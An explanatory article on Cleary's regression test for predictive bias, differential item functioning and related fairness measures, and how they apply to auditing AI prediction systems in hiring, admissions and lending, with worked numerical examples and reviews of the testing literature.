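# Cleary's regression test and differential item functioning as audits of AI prediction systems

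## Tests, scores, outcomes and constructs

Cleary's regression test and differential item functioning are statistical checks for bias against a group of people. Psychologists devised both for the tests that colleges and employers use to select applicants. The American psychologist T. Anne Cleary published her test in 1968. It checks whether a test score predicts a later result, such as college grades, equally well for every group. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is present when people of equal ability but different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Lenders, courts and employers now sort people using predictions from software trained on past records, and some researchers have applied both checks to that software. Whether the checks work on such software depends on how closely it resembles a test, and especially on whether anyone can say what it measures.

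### The parts of a hiring test

Suppose an insurance company gives applicants for a clerk's job a 40-question test of numerical reasoning. Each question is an *item*, the number of correct answers is the *score*, and numerical reasoning is the *construct*. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) defines a construct as a "concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure", a definition taken from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American rulebook for test makers. The company can't observe the construct, so it infers from the forty answers how well the applicant reasons with numbers.

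A year after the clerks are hired, a supervisor rates each one's work from 1 to 5. This rating is the *outcome*, which psychometricians, the specialists who build and evaluate psychological tests, call the *criterion*. It differs from the construct because it also reflects punctuality, the clerk's training and the supervisor's opinion of the clerk.

The *decision* is a further step, in which the company interviews everyone who scores 32 or more. It could lower the cutoff to 26 without changing any scores. Early writers on test bias disagreed about which of these parts to judge. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history of the field written for machine learning researchers, Cleary treated bias as a property of the test itself, while the psychologist Robert Thorndike and others treated fairness as a property of how an institution uses the scores.

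### An AI predictor beside the test

Now give the same company a program that reads résumés. Its developers train it on the files of past clerks, and it learns which features of a résumé went with high ratings. Hutchinson and Mitchell's comparison of tests with models, extended to the remaining parts of the hiring case, looks like this:

| Hiring test | Résumé program | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
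| Item and the applicant's answer | Input feature and its value | Suggestive |
| Scoring rule, usually a sum | Learned model | Suggestive |
| Score | Model output | Exact |
| Outcome (the later rating) | Training label | Exact if the label records the result the company wants to predict |
| Decision at a cut score | Decision at a threshold | Exact |
| Construct | Often none that anyone has stated | No settled counterpart |

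The match is exact wherever a calculation needs only a person's group, score, outcome and decision. Hutchinson and Mitchell write these as A, R, Y and D, and a formula in those letters holds whether R came from a paper test or a neural network. Cleary's test is such a calculation and needs only one small adjustment. A test score comes in points, so someone has to fit a line that turns 30 points into a predicted rating, whereas the résumé program can output a predicted rating directly.

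Test items and model features are less alike. A test writer composes each question to draw on numerical reasoning, and every applicant faces the same questions, whereas the features of a résumé were not composed to measure anything. Tay, Woo and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, call such material "organic data", in contrast to the designed data of a survey or exam, and point out that a model often has far more inputs than there were people in its training data.

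Tests and learned models also differ in how they are scored. Hutchinson and Mitchell hold that much of the mathematics carries over, but they have in mind the usual scoring rule for a test, a weighted sum, in which a right answer to a given question adds the same amount whatever else the applicant got right. A learned model can combine its inputs in other ways. In an example from Tay and colleagues, a high-pitched voice counts as a sign of extraversion only when the speaker is also loud. An auditor can compare how different groups answer a single test question, but pitch in this example makes no fixed contribution to the score that could be compared in the same way.

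The training label is harder to classify because it can be an outcome or stand in for a construct. In the résumé program it is an outcome. It stands in for a construct in another program Tay and colleagues describe, which other researchers trained on the Facebook posts of more than 60,000 users to predict how those users had described their own personalities. Tay and colleagues conclude that a learned model is only analogous to a psychometrician's measurement model. A measurement model relates observed scores to an unobserved construct, whereas a learned model is fitted to another observed score, which may itself be wrong.

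Hutchinson and Mitchell's notation has no separate letter to distinguish the construct from the target variable, Y. The original definition of an unbiased item refers to people "with the same ability", but their restatement uses Y instead. This may be acceptable for a mathematics test, but for a program trained on supervisors' ratings, it would mean treating the ratings as the ability.

The test writer can finish all forty questions before any clerk has a rating, so the ratings provide an outside check on the test. The résumé program, however, gets its weights from the ratings, which serve as its training labels. If supervisors rated some group unfairly low, the unfairness can affect both the program's predictions and the standard the company later uses to judge them.

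### Average differences and bias

Psychometricians do not call a test biased just because two groups have different average scores, though many people would. Suppose women average 30 on the clerks' test and men average 26. Suppose also that clerks who score 30 earn an average rating of 3.6 and clerks who score 26 earn an average of 3.2, whether they are men or women. The test then predicts the ratings of both sexes correctly, and the gap in scores corresponds to a gap in ratings.

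The professional bodies take the same position. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), answered a letter that asked the University of California to stop using admission tests. It quoted the *Standards*, under which group differences "should trigger heightened scrutiny" but do not in themselves show that a use of a test is biased or unfair. It also compared criticizing test scores for reflecting social inequality to blaming a thermometer for global warming.

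The logical point is sound, because a gap in average scores is compatible with both an accurate test and a biased one. The thermometer analogy is weaker, because it assumes that the instrument is accurate, which the critics dispute. NCME also accuses the letter of confusing correlation with causality, but then asserts, without giving evidence, that unequal educational opportunities cause the score gaps.

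Equal group averages don't show that a measure is unbiased either. Tay and colleagues construct a case in which a measure scores one group's strong members too high and its weak members too low. The errors cancel and the two groups have the same mean, even though almost everyone in the mismeasured group has a wrong score.

The gap can still do harm. If the clerks' scores follow a bell curve within each sex, with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 34 percent of women and 12 percent of men reach the cut score of 32. Employment specialists call such a result *adverse impact*. Under US law, an employer whose test produces it may have to show that the test is related to the job, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

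Some members of the testing profession also make a moral case. Rodriguez and Thurlow imagine a reading test that marks 80 to 90 percent of a district's students of color for remedial teaching but only 10 percent of its White students. They would drop the test "regardless of technical or psychometric quality", even if it passed every statistical check for bias.

### Predictive bias and measurement bias

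If we set averages aside, two questions about bias remain. The first is whether outcomes differ by group among people with equal scores. The second is whether scores differ by group among people who are equal on the construct.

*Predictive bias*, or differential prediction, is a group difference in the relation between score and outcome that makes a single prediction rule systematically wrong for some group. The standard example is the SAT, the American college admission test. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, review a 2013 analysis of College Board data on more than 475,000 students, which found *overprediction* for Black students: their predicted college grades were consistently higher than the grades they earned. *Underprediction* is the reverse, and it is more clearly unfair to applicants. For example, a company whose rule underpredicts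 men's job ratings turns away men who would have done the job well. The SAT result alone does not show where the bias lies. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the test may be biased, but less so than the grades.

*Measurement bias* is a group difference in scores or item responses among people who are equal on the construct. Suppose question 17 of the clerks' test asks for a baseball player's batting average. Two applicants divide equally well, but one grew up in a country where nobody plays baseball and does not know how to calculate a batting average. That applicant loses a point for a reason unrelated to numerical reasoning. This bias does not depend on supervisors' ratings or on whether the company hires anyone.

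Measurement bias is hard to test for in practice because doing so requires comparing people who are equal on an unobserved construct. Test makers usually use the total score as a stand-in for the construct. Tay and colleagues, who adapt the idea to learned models, use the training label instead. They check whether the model scores people with the same label differently depending on their group. This check can detect distortion that the model adds, but not distortion already in the label.

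### Groups and audits

A *group*, or subgroup, is a set of people who share a value of a recorded attribute, such as sex or age band. Groups can also combine attributes. Tay and colleagues cite research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Checking sex and skin color separately could understate that difference. A *protected attribute* is one on which law or policy forbids discrimination. A *subgroup audit* computes the same quantity, such as a prediction's average error, for each group and compares the results.

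Someone chooses the groups for an audit before any statistics are computed, and the audit cannot examine a group that nobody recorded. Rodriguez and Thurlow write "racialized status" instead of "race" because they hold that societies assign people to racial groups and that the categories are not facts of nature. An auditor can accept this and still use the categories, since people are discriminated against on the basis of them.

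### Civil rights law and the testing *Standards*

These checks originated in the United States and grew out of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI of the act barred discrimination by race, color or national origin in institutions that receive federal money, including universities, and Title VII barred employers from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, the public soon asked whether admission and hiring tests broke the new law, and psychologists began to define bias mathematically. In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied employment, called discrimination unfair when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of being hired. Cleary's definition followed two years later. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists made a broader criticism and called for a moratorium on standardized tests. Research on formal definitions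 of fair selection was active until 1976 and then nearly stopped, with no agreement on which definition was right, though work on bias in single questions continued.

The profession's current position on fairness is in the *Standards*, published jointly by NCME, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association (APA). The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* reports that the 1999 edition left fairness largely outside the test developer's job because there was "limited or no consensus" on what it meant. The 2014 edition has a single chapter on fairness and treats it, along with validity and reliability, as a foundation of testing. In the wording that Rodriguez and Thurlow quote, a fair test "reflects the same construct(s) for all test takers", and its scores mean the same thing for everyone in the intended population.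 It also gives nobody an advantage or disadvantage because of characteristics that are irrelevant to the construct.

The chapter sets out four views of fairness around this definition: equitable treatment during testing, absence of measurement bias, access to the construct (a blind applicant, for example, needs a version of the test that does not depend on sight), and valid interpretation of each person's score. It also discusses predictive bias, but it does not require equal average scores across groups.

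Every part of the definition refers to a construct, which suits a test whose makers wrote down in advance what it should measure. The definition is harder to apply to the résumé program, whose makers may have specified only a label. The 2014 revision anticipated one problem with such software. NCME's *Testing Standards*, an overview of the edition, mentions the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate complex applications, and gives automated essay scoring as an example.

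The 2014 edition is still in force as of early December 2026, but a revision is under way. The three bodies collected comments on the 2014 edition in the summer of 2023, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who are to rewrite it. AERA and NCME presented proposed changes and heard reactions in three joint sessions at their annual meetings in April 2026. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the session on the foundations chapters, which include fairness, for April 10. No new edition has followed, and the APA's comment portal had no open call about the Standards in the autumn. Employers who follow SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) also depend on the 2014 edition, because the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology wrote the *Principles* to be consistent with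 it.

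## Cleary's definition of test bias and how it is tested

### Cleary's three colleges

Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), took up a question that earlier research on the SAT had left open. Most of that research compared correlations, which measure how closely scores and grades rise and fall together. The correlations at Black colleges were about as high as was usual for White students. The evidence from integrated colleges was less clear. In 1963 Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin reported on Black students who had entered such colleges in the 1950s, and in their data SAT scores did not distinguish the students who graduated from those who did not.

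In the ETS research bulletin *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a subgroup if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made" for its members when the test is used to predict the outcome it was designed for. To apply the definition, an auditor fits one regression line to everyone's data, uses it to predict each person's outcome, and checks whether the predictions for any group are consistently too high or too low. Cleary added that this kind of bias might suggest unfairness, particularly when the predictions are too low. Later authors usually cite the journal version, Cleary (1968).

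Correlations cannot show whether a test is biased in Cleary's sense, because two groups can have the same correlation between scores and grades even when one group earns lower grades at every score. A single regression line then mispredicts grades for both groups.

Data for the study were hard to get because few integrated colleges had enough Black students to analyze, and most kept no record of race. At the first college, two people independently classified the students from their identification photographs, and a third judge settled disagreements. Cleary then checked the result against a list from the NAACP. She compared the Black students with two samples of White students, one matched to them on curriculum and class year and one drawn at random. Where she could, she added the students' high school class rank as a second predictor.

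At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, and the common line overpredicted Black students' grades. She concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favor of Black students at that one college. These results are weak evidence for a general conclusion about the SAT. One of the eastern colleges had only 148 Black students, so the test could have missed a real difference there, and according to the bulletin's summary, the three colleges do not represent the full range of colleges in the United States.

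Cleary's definition concerns average errors. Some later writers also require outcomes to scatter equally widely around the regression line in every group, a condition called equal error variance. Suppose the line correctly predicts an average mark of 60 for certain applicants from two groups, and the pass mark is 55. If individual marks scatter with a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 10 in the other, about 84 percent of the first group will pass but only 69 percent of the second. This difference does not count as bias under Cleary's definition, because the predicted average is correct for both groups.

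### The regression model and the order of tests

Psychologists now usually run Cleary's check as a *moderated regression*, in which the effect of the score can depend on the group:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG + e

Y is the outcome and X is the score. G is 0 for members of one group, the *reference group*, and 1 for members of the other, the *focal group*. The last term, e, is whatever part of the outcome the model fails to predict. For an auditor the coefficients mean the following:

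- b0 is the reference group's predicted outcome at a score of zero. It says nothing about bias.
- b1 is the reference group's slope, the number of outcome points that go with one more score point. If it is close to zero, the score hardly predicts anything for that group.
- b2 is the intercept difference. If the slopes are equal, it is the gap between the two groups' average outcomes at every score.
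- b3 is the slope difference. If it is not zero, the gap between the groups changes along the scale.

At any score x, the gap is b2 + b3x. When the slopes differ, b2 alone gives the gap only at a score of zero, and there may be no applicants with that score. Aguinis and Culpepper describe the coefficient in such a model as an average effect across the range of scores. That is correct only if the auditor has subtracted the average score from everyone's score, so that zero represents an average applicant.

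The tests come in a fixed order, which Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, set out as comparisons between models:

1. Compare the full model with the common line, Y = b0 + b1X + e. If adding G and XG does not improve the prediction significantly, the auditor has found no evidence of predictive bias and stops.
2. If it does, compare the full model with a model of parallel lines, Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + e. A significant improvement from XG indicates a slope difference.
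3. If the slopes do not differ significantly, compare the parallel lines with the common line. A significant improvement from G indicates an intercept difference.

Each comparison uses R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. The test statistic is

F = [(R² of larger model − R² of smaller model) / q] / [(1 − R² of larger model) / (n − k − 1)]

where q is the number of terms added, k is the number of predictors in the larger model and n is the number of people. With more than two groups, the model needs one G variable for each group except the reference group. The *Standards* also accept a simpler approach, in which the auditor fits the common line and looks for systematic deviations from it in each group.

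Many AI tools predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults. Auditors then usually use logistic regression, which replaces Y with the logarithm of the odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the outcome. The coefficients keep their roles but are now in log-odds units, and likelihood-ratio tests replace the F tests. An auditor should convert the results back to probabilities, because equal slopes on the log-odds scale do not mean an equal gap in probability. For example, suppose b2 is −0.5 and b3 is 0. Where the reference group has a 50 percent chance of the outcome, a focal-group member has a 38 percent chance, but where the reference group has a 90 percent chance, the focal-group member has about an 85 percent chance. If the tool already outputs probabilities, an auditor can also check calibration within groups, which is more direct.

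### A worked example

Suppose a college gives applicants a test and later records each student's average mark, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Groups A and B are the same size and have the same distribution of test scores. The line that predicts marks from test score X is 20 + 0.6X for group A and 14 + 0.6X for group B. Because the groups match in size and scores, the common line is halfway between their lines, at 17 + 0.6X.

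Among students who score 50 on the test, group A averages 50 on the outcome and group B averages 44, while the common line predicts 47 for both. The line underpredicts group A by 3 points and overpredicts group B by 3 points at every score. With A as the reference group, b2 is −6 and b3 is 0.

Suppose the college admits everyone with a predicted mark of at least 50, which on the common line requires a test score of at least 55. The college then rejects members of group A who scored between 50 and 55, even though their marks would have averaged 50 or more, and admits members of group B who scored between 55 and 60, whose marks will average less than 50.

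The errors are equal only because the groups are the same size. If group B made up a tenth of the students, the common line would underpredict group A by 0.6 points and overpredict group B by 5.4.

If the groups are again equal in size but group A averages 55 on the test and group B 45, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, the common line becomes 11 + 0.72X, while each group's own line stays the same. The common line is steeper because group A has both higher scores and higher marks, so its slope absorbs part of the gap between the groups. The average error shrinks from 3 points to 2.4 in each group, although the gap in marks between students with equal scores is still 6. An auditor who looks only at deviations from the common line will therefore understate the gap.

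Slope differences have a different effect. If group A's line is still 20 + 0.6X, group B's line is 30 + 0.4X, and both groups again average 50 on the test, the common line is 25 + 0.5X.

| Score | Group A's average mark | Group B's average mark | Common prediction | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 2 too high | 2 too low |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | None | None |
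| 70 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 2 too low | 2 too high |

The average error is zero in each group, so a check of average errors would pass this test. A selective college that admits only applicants near 70 would still underpredict every group A applicant it considers. The coefficients can also mislead a careless reader. Here b2 is +10, which describes only students with a score of zero but could be mistaken for a large advantage for group B as a whole.

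Cleary's wording fits parallel regression lines better than crossing ones. She described predictions that are consistently too high or too low for a subgroup, but when the lines cross, predictions are too high for some members and too low for others. The SIOP *Principles* now count a difference in either slope or intercept as predictive bias.

### Measuring the size of a difference

A significance test measures only how surprising a difference as large as the observed one would be if the true difference were zero. The result depends heavily on sample size. A gap of 0.02 standard deviations is highly significant with 240,000 people in each of two groups, while a gap twenty times as large, 0.4 standard deviations, is not significant with 40 people in each.

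The increase in R² from adding G is a common measure of the size of the gap between groups, but it shrinks when one group is small, even if each member of that group faces the same gap. If the groups have equal scores and the gap is half a standard deviation of the outcome, adding G raises R² by about .06 when the groups are equal in size and by about .01 when the focal group is 5 percent of the total.

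The psychologists Nye and Sackett proposed a family of measures called dMod in 2017 to express the difference in more useful units. RDocumentation's *compute_dmod_par*, the manual page for software that calculates them, defines the basic version, signed dMod. At each score, subtract the focal group's predicted outcome from the reference group's. Average these differences over the focal group's own distribution of scores, then divide by the standard deviation of the reference group's outcomes. For straight lines over the full range of scores, this comes to

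signed dMod = [(reference intercept − focal intercept) + (reference slope − focal slope) × focal mean score] / reference outcome SD

A positive value means the reference group's line overpredicts the focal group. If marks in group A have a standard deviation of 10, the parallel lines above give (20 − 14)/10, or 0.6. The full 6-point gap counts because the baseline is the reference group's line, not the common line.

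For the crossing lines, signed dMod is zero because overprediction of high scorers in group B cancels underprediction of low scorers. Unsigned dMod avoids this by averaging the sizes of the differences. If test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, unsigned dMod is about 0.16. The other dMod indices measure underprediction and overprediction separately and give the smallest and largest differences on the scale. All the averages cover the focal group's whole score range, so an auditor whose client uses a fixed cutoff should also report the gap at that cutoff.

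Another approach counts wrong decisions. Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, separated the mistakes that any imperfect test causes from those that arise because someone uses a biased test as if it were unbiased. The rejections of group A members in the worked example are of the second kind. These counts are easy to understand but can be unstable. In 2010 Aguinis and colleagues applied the method to two comparisons of Black and White workers from one employment study. A common line would have wrongly rejected about 250 of 1,212 Black workers in the first comparison and wrongly accepted about 1,134 of 6,296 in the second. Because the test was only weakly related to job ratings, predicted ratings bunched near the average. The chosen cutoff was also near the average, so a tiny shift in the line would move many people across the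 cutoff.

### Findings on admission and employment tests

In *Test Bias*, Temp (1971) repeated Cleary's analysis at 13 integrated institutions. At many of them, no single equation fitted both Black and White students. But when Temp used an equation suited to White students to predict Black students' grades, the predictions were about right or too high.

Much larger samples have since given the same result for Black students. Mattern and Patterson (2013) analyzed more than 475,000 students for the College Board in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*. They predicted first-year college grades from SAT scores and high school grades together, and plotted the regression lines for each comparison. The common prediction was also too high for Hispanic students, but too low for women. The comparisons were between 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students, 35,681 Hispanic and 308,818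 White students, and 257,336 women and 220,433 men. Newsom (2025), in course notes on psychological measurement, lists Native American students among those whose grades the SAT overpredicts.

Mattern and Patterson called the differences minimal. Adding the intercept difference raised R² by .004 to .032, and adding the slope difference raised it by .001 to .013, depending on the groups and on statistical corrections. For the reason given above, increases this small can occur even when the gap between groups is substantial. An increase of .032 requires an intercept gap of about a third of a standard deviation in grades if the groups are equal in size, and a larger gap if they are not.

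Employment tests show a similar pattern for Black workers. The largest study that Aguinis and colleagues describe is Rotundo and Sackett's 1999 analysis of records that the US Employment Service collected from 1972 to 1987. It compared 17,020 White workers with the two samples of Black workers mentioned above, and found no difference between Black and White workers in the slope relating general aptitude test scores to supervisors' ratings. When studies of ability tests find a difference, it is usually in the intercept and causes a shared regression line to overpredict the minority group's performance. Researchers in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa have reported the same for other groups.

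The evidence on test bias for Hispanic workers is contested. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a 2020 meta-analysis by Berry and colleagues, which pooled 305 samples with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 White workers and concluded that ability tests would often be biased against Hispanic applicants. In *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and Berry found the opposite from 119 studies of the Employment Service's aptitude test, with tests overpredicting Hispanic workers' performance by .04 to .20 standard deviations. Part of the disagreement is over how to correct for *range restriction*, which arises because employers have ratings only for people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. A difference of this size evidently depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

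Psychologists also disagree about whether to call overprediction bias. Some describe it as an absence of bias, meaning bias *against* the minority group. Under Cleary's definition, it is bias whichever group benefits.

### The dispute over slope differences

By 2010 most specialists accepted that slopes rarely differ between groups and that intercept differences favor minorities. Aguinis and colleagues argued that the standard procedure could produce both findings even if neither were true. They simulated more than 15 billion samples, varying the true bias, sample size, share of minority applicants, reliability of the scores and ratings, and range restriction.

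They objected that tests for slope differences have low *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Validation studies are usually small, with typical samples of around 70 to 110 people in the reviews they cite. Unequal group sizes reduce power further. A comparison of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers is about as informative as one between two groups of 2,260 each. Measurement error and range restriction also reduce power.

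They also argued that intercept differences are inflated because unreliable scores can produce a difference where none exists. They calculated that if a test's reliability is .80 and the group averages are one standard deviation apart, a study of 1,500 people would report a nonexistent intercept difference 46 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

The general warning about power is sound, but their best-known illustration is weaker than it looks. They calculated the power of Rotundo and Sackett's two comparisons to detect the tiny differences that the study had observed. The results were .101 and .051, far below the customary target of .80. In the second comparison, the correlation between scores and ratings was .15 for White workers and .14 for Black workers. A test at the usual 5 percent level finds a significant difference about 5 percent of the time even when none exists,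 so a power of .051 shows only that the observed difference was close to zero, not that the study would have missed a large one.

An earlier review supports the same conclusion. In *Effect Size and Power in Assessing Moderating Effects of Categorical Variables*, Aguinis, Beaty and colleagues (2005) examined 30 years of regression studies that tested whether an effect varied between groups. In 72 percent of the tests, power was at least .80 to detect an effect conventionally called small. The median effect was .002, about a tenth of that size. They suspected that measurement error and similar problems had shrunk the observed effects. Even if so, the argument is mostly about whether very small differences matter. A simulation cannot show whether real slopes differ, so for that question Aguinis and colleagues (2010) relied on theories about stereotype threat and about the different meaning a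 test may have for people who expect discrimination.

Mattern and Patterson wrote their 2013 study as a reply. Both worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT, but they published detailed statistics for every college, which their critics reused. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, found that differential prediction varied among the 176 colleges by more than sample size, range restriction and other statistical artifacts could explain. An average across colleges could therefore be inaccurate for any one college.

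Dahlke set out to refute both papers in a doctoral dissertation, *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems* (2019). Dahlke and Sackett followed it with *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), which the College Board funded. They argued that researchers should combine the SAT sections and high school grades into one composite before testing for bias, because a college that adds up the predictors decides based on the total. Using dMod-style effect sizes, they found that the familiar pattern by race and ethnicity held across colleges.

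Aguinis and Culpepper responded using the same kind of composite but a different statistic, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data. The model with both slope and intercept differences ranked best in all 247 comparisons of Black and White students and all 264 of Latinx and White students. This consistency is surprising because the AIC tended to favor parallel lines in their own simulations when the true slope difference was close to zero. Those simulations used samples of 1,000 with a tenth in the focal group, which is close to the average college cohort here. The AIC also ranks models without measuring the size of the bias, so the result does not contradict Dahlke and Sackett's finding that the differences are small.

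They also objected that Dahlke and Sackett had used an effect size to judge whether bias exists, although the two had described it as a complement to significance tests. This objection seems less important for an auditor, whose client needs to know how many grade points or rating points a group gains or loses. The variation among colleges matters more in practice. As early as 1971, Temp concluded that no general statement held for all 13 institutions, and urged admissions officers to study their own students routinely.

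## How Cleary's criterion relates to calibration and equal error rates

Machine learning researchers usually define fairness through conditions on the score R, the outcome Y and the group G, rather than through regression lines. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, groups the dozens of published conditions into three families. In the formulas, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

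- *Independence*, R ⊥ G: the score is unrelated to group. Any single cutoff then accepts the same share of every group.
- *Separation*, R ⊥ G | Y: among people with the same outcome, the score is unrelated to group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal *true positive rates* (the share of people with the outcome whom the decision marks as positive) and equal *false positive rates* (the same share among people without the outcome).
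- *Sufficiency*, Y ⊥ G | R: among people with the same score, the outcome is unrelated to group.

The clerks' test, which more women than men passed, violates independence, though psychometricians do not count that alone as bias.

### When Cleary's criterion amounts to sufficiency

Cleary's criterion is closest to sufficiency, because both compare the outcomes of people with equal scores. But sufficiency applies to the whole distribution of outcomes at each score, while Cleary compared only average outcomes and estimated them with straight lines.

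Cleary's criterion and sufficiency coincide when score and outcome are jointly normal within each group and outcomes scatter equally around the regression line in every group. Under joint normality, the average outcome changes in a straight line with the score, and outcomes at each score follow a bell curve around that average. Groups with the same line and the same scatter therefore have the same distribution of outcomes at every score. Hutchinson and Mitchell list only normality, but equal scatter is also necessary. The earlier example of two groups with the same predicted mark but different scatter meets Cleary's criterion and violates sufficiency.

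When an outcome is yes or no, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, the probability of repayment at a given score determines the whole distribution of outcomes at that score, including its scatter. If that probability is the same for every group at every score, sufficiency holds exactly.

An auditor using Cleary's test can also find a difference between groups where sufficiency holds. *Classification* presents her condition as a consequence of sufficiency, but this is true only if the average outcome follows a straight line. Suppose students who score 40, 50 and 60 on a test earn average marks of 50, 52 and 60, and a student's group makes no difference to marks at any score. If half of group B scores 40 and half scores 50, the line through B's results has a slope of 0.2. If half of group A scores 50 and half scores 60, A's line has a slope of 0.8. The auditor would report a large difference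 in slope, although both groups follow the same curve. Adding a squared term for the score to the regression guards against this mistake.

### Equal lines, calibration and correct averages

A score can satisfy sufficiency and still be wrong for everyone. If only 40 percent of applicants with a predicted repayment probability of 0.8 repay their loans, in group A and group B alike, the score treats the groups equally but is twice as high as it should be. *Calibration within groups* rules this out. It requires that, among members of each group with a predicted probability of r, a fraction r have the outcome:

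P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every r and g

A lender can calibrate a score that satisfies sufficiency by relabeling it, here by replacing 0.8 with 0.4 for everyone. *Classification* therefore treats sufficiency and calibration within groups as essentially equivalent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, does not separate the terms. She calls a score well calibrated if it reflects the same likelihood of the outcome in both groups, which is sufficiency, and notes that the testing literature describes such a score as free from predictive bias.

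A *correct average for each group* is easier to achieve. It requires only that a group's average prediction equal its average outcome, a condition that Hutchinson and Mitchell trace to a 1973 proposal by Jones. An auditor who regresses the outcome on a predicted probability, using the model from the previous section, can distinguish the three conditions by their coefficients:

| Condition | What the regression shows |
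|---|---|
| Equal lines across groups | b2 and b3 are zero |
| Calibration within groups | b2 and b3 are zero, b0 is 0 and b1 is 1 |
| Correct average for each group | At the group's average prediction, its line gives an outcome equal to that prediction |

If a tool has equal regression lines across groups but isn't calibrated, it is wrong in the same way for everybody. When the average predictions are correct but the lines differ, the errors cancel out, as in the earlier example of crossing lines. Calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but these coefficients don't prove calibration, because a curve that winds around the line Y = R can also produce them.

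### Why error rates differ when base rates differ

Suppose a lender's program estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and outputs only two values, 0.2 and 0.8. The program is calibrated in both groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B receive 0.8, and the lender approves everyone above 0.5. If each group has 100 applicants, and the lender could somehow learn what would have happened to the applicants it refused, the figures would be as follows:

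| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (0.8): would repay / would default | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Refused (0.2): would repay / would default | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or about 6% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |

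Cleary's test finds no bias here, because both groups have the same regression line, Y = R. Yet the lender refuses half of the people in group B who would have repaid, and only a fifth of those in group A. This difference arises because a larger share of B's applicants have a score of 0.2, so a larger share of its reliable borrowers are refused.

The lender could equalize both error rates, but only by approving some applicants at random. It would approve a random 68 percent of the group A applicants with a score of 0.8, every group B applicant with a score of 0.8, and a random 8 percent of the group B applicants with a score of 0.2. The true positive rate would then be 54 percent and the false positive rate 14 percent in both groups. But approval would no longer imply the same chance of repayment in both groups, because 80 percent of A's borrowers would repay and only 65 percent of B's.

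Chouldechova's formula shows why. Let p be the base rate, PPV the *positive predictive value* (the share of people marked positive who have the outcome), and FPR and TPR the false and true positive rates. In every group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the lender's case, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.47 for group B, so the groups can't have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In the Florida court records that Chouldechova analyzed, the base rate of reoffending was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

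The formula concerns decisions at a cutoff, and calibration does not guarantee equal PPVs there. If a score is calibrated but most approved applicants in one group score 0.9 and most in another score 0.6, the approved applicants in the two groups will repay at different rates. The lender's program avoids this only because every approved applicant gets the same score.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a result for the scores themselves, with no cutoff. They combined calibration within groups with two balance conditions: people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. Call these averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so

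(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is also the same, so the base rates must be equal unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The lender's program satisfies neither balance condition. People who would repay have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and people who would default have average scores of 0.32 and 0.24. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. Their proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a program's.

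An auditor should therefore expect unequal error rates from any imperfect tool that is calibrated within groups with different base rates. Unequal error rates are not evidence of predictive bias, and passing Cleary's test does not answer an objection to the error rates. The theorems do not fix the size of the gap, though, and a program that distinguished more of group B's reliable borrowers from the rest would shrink it.

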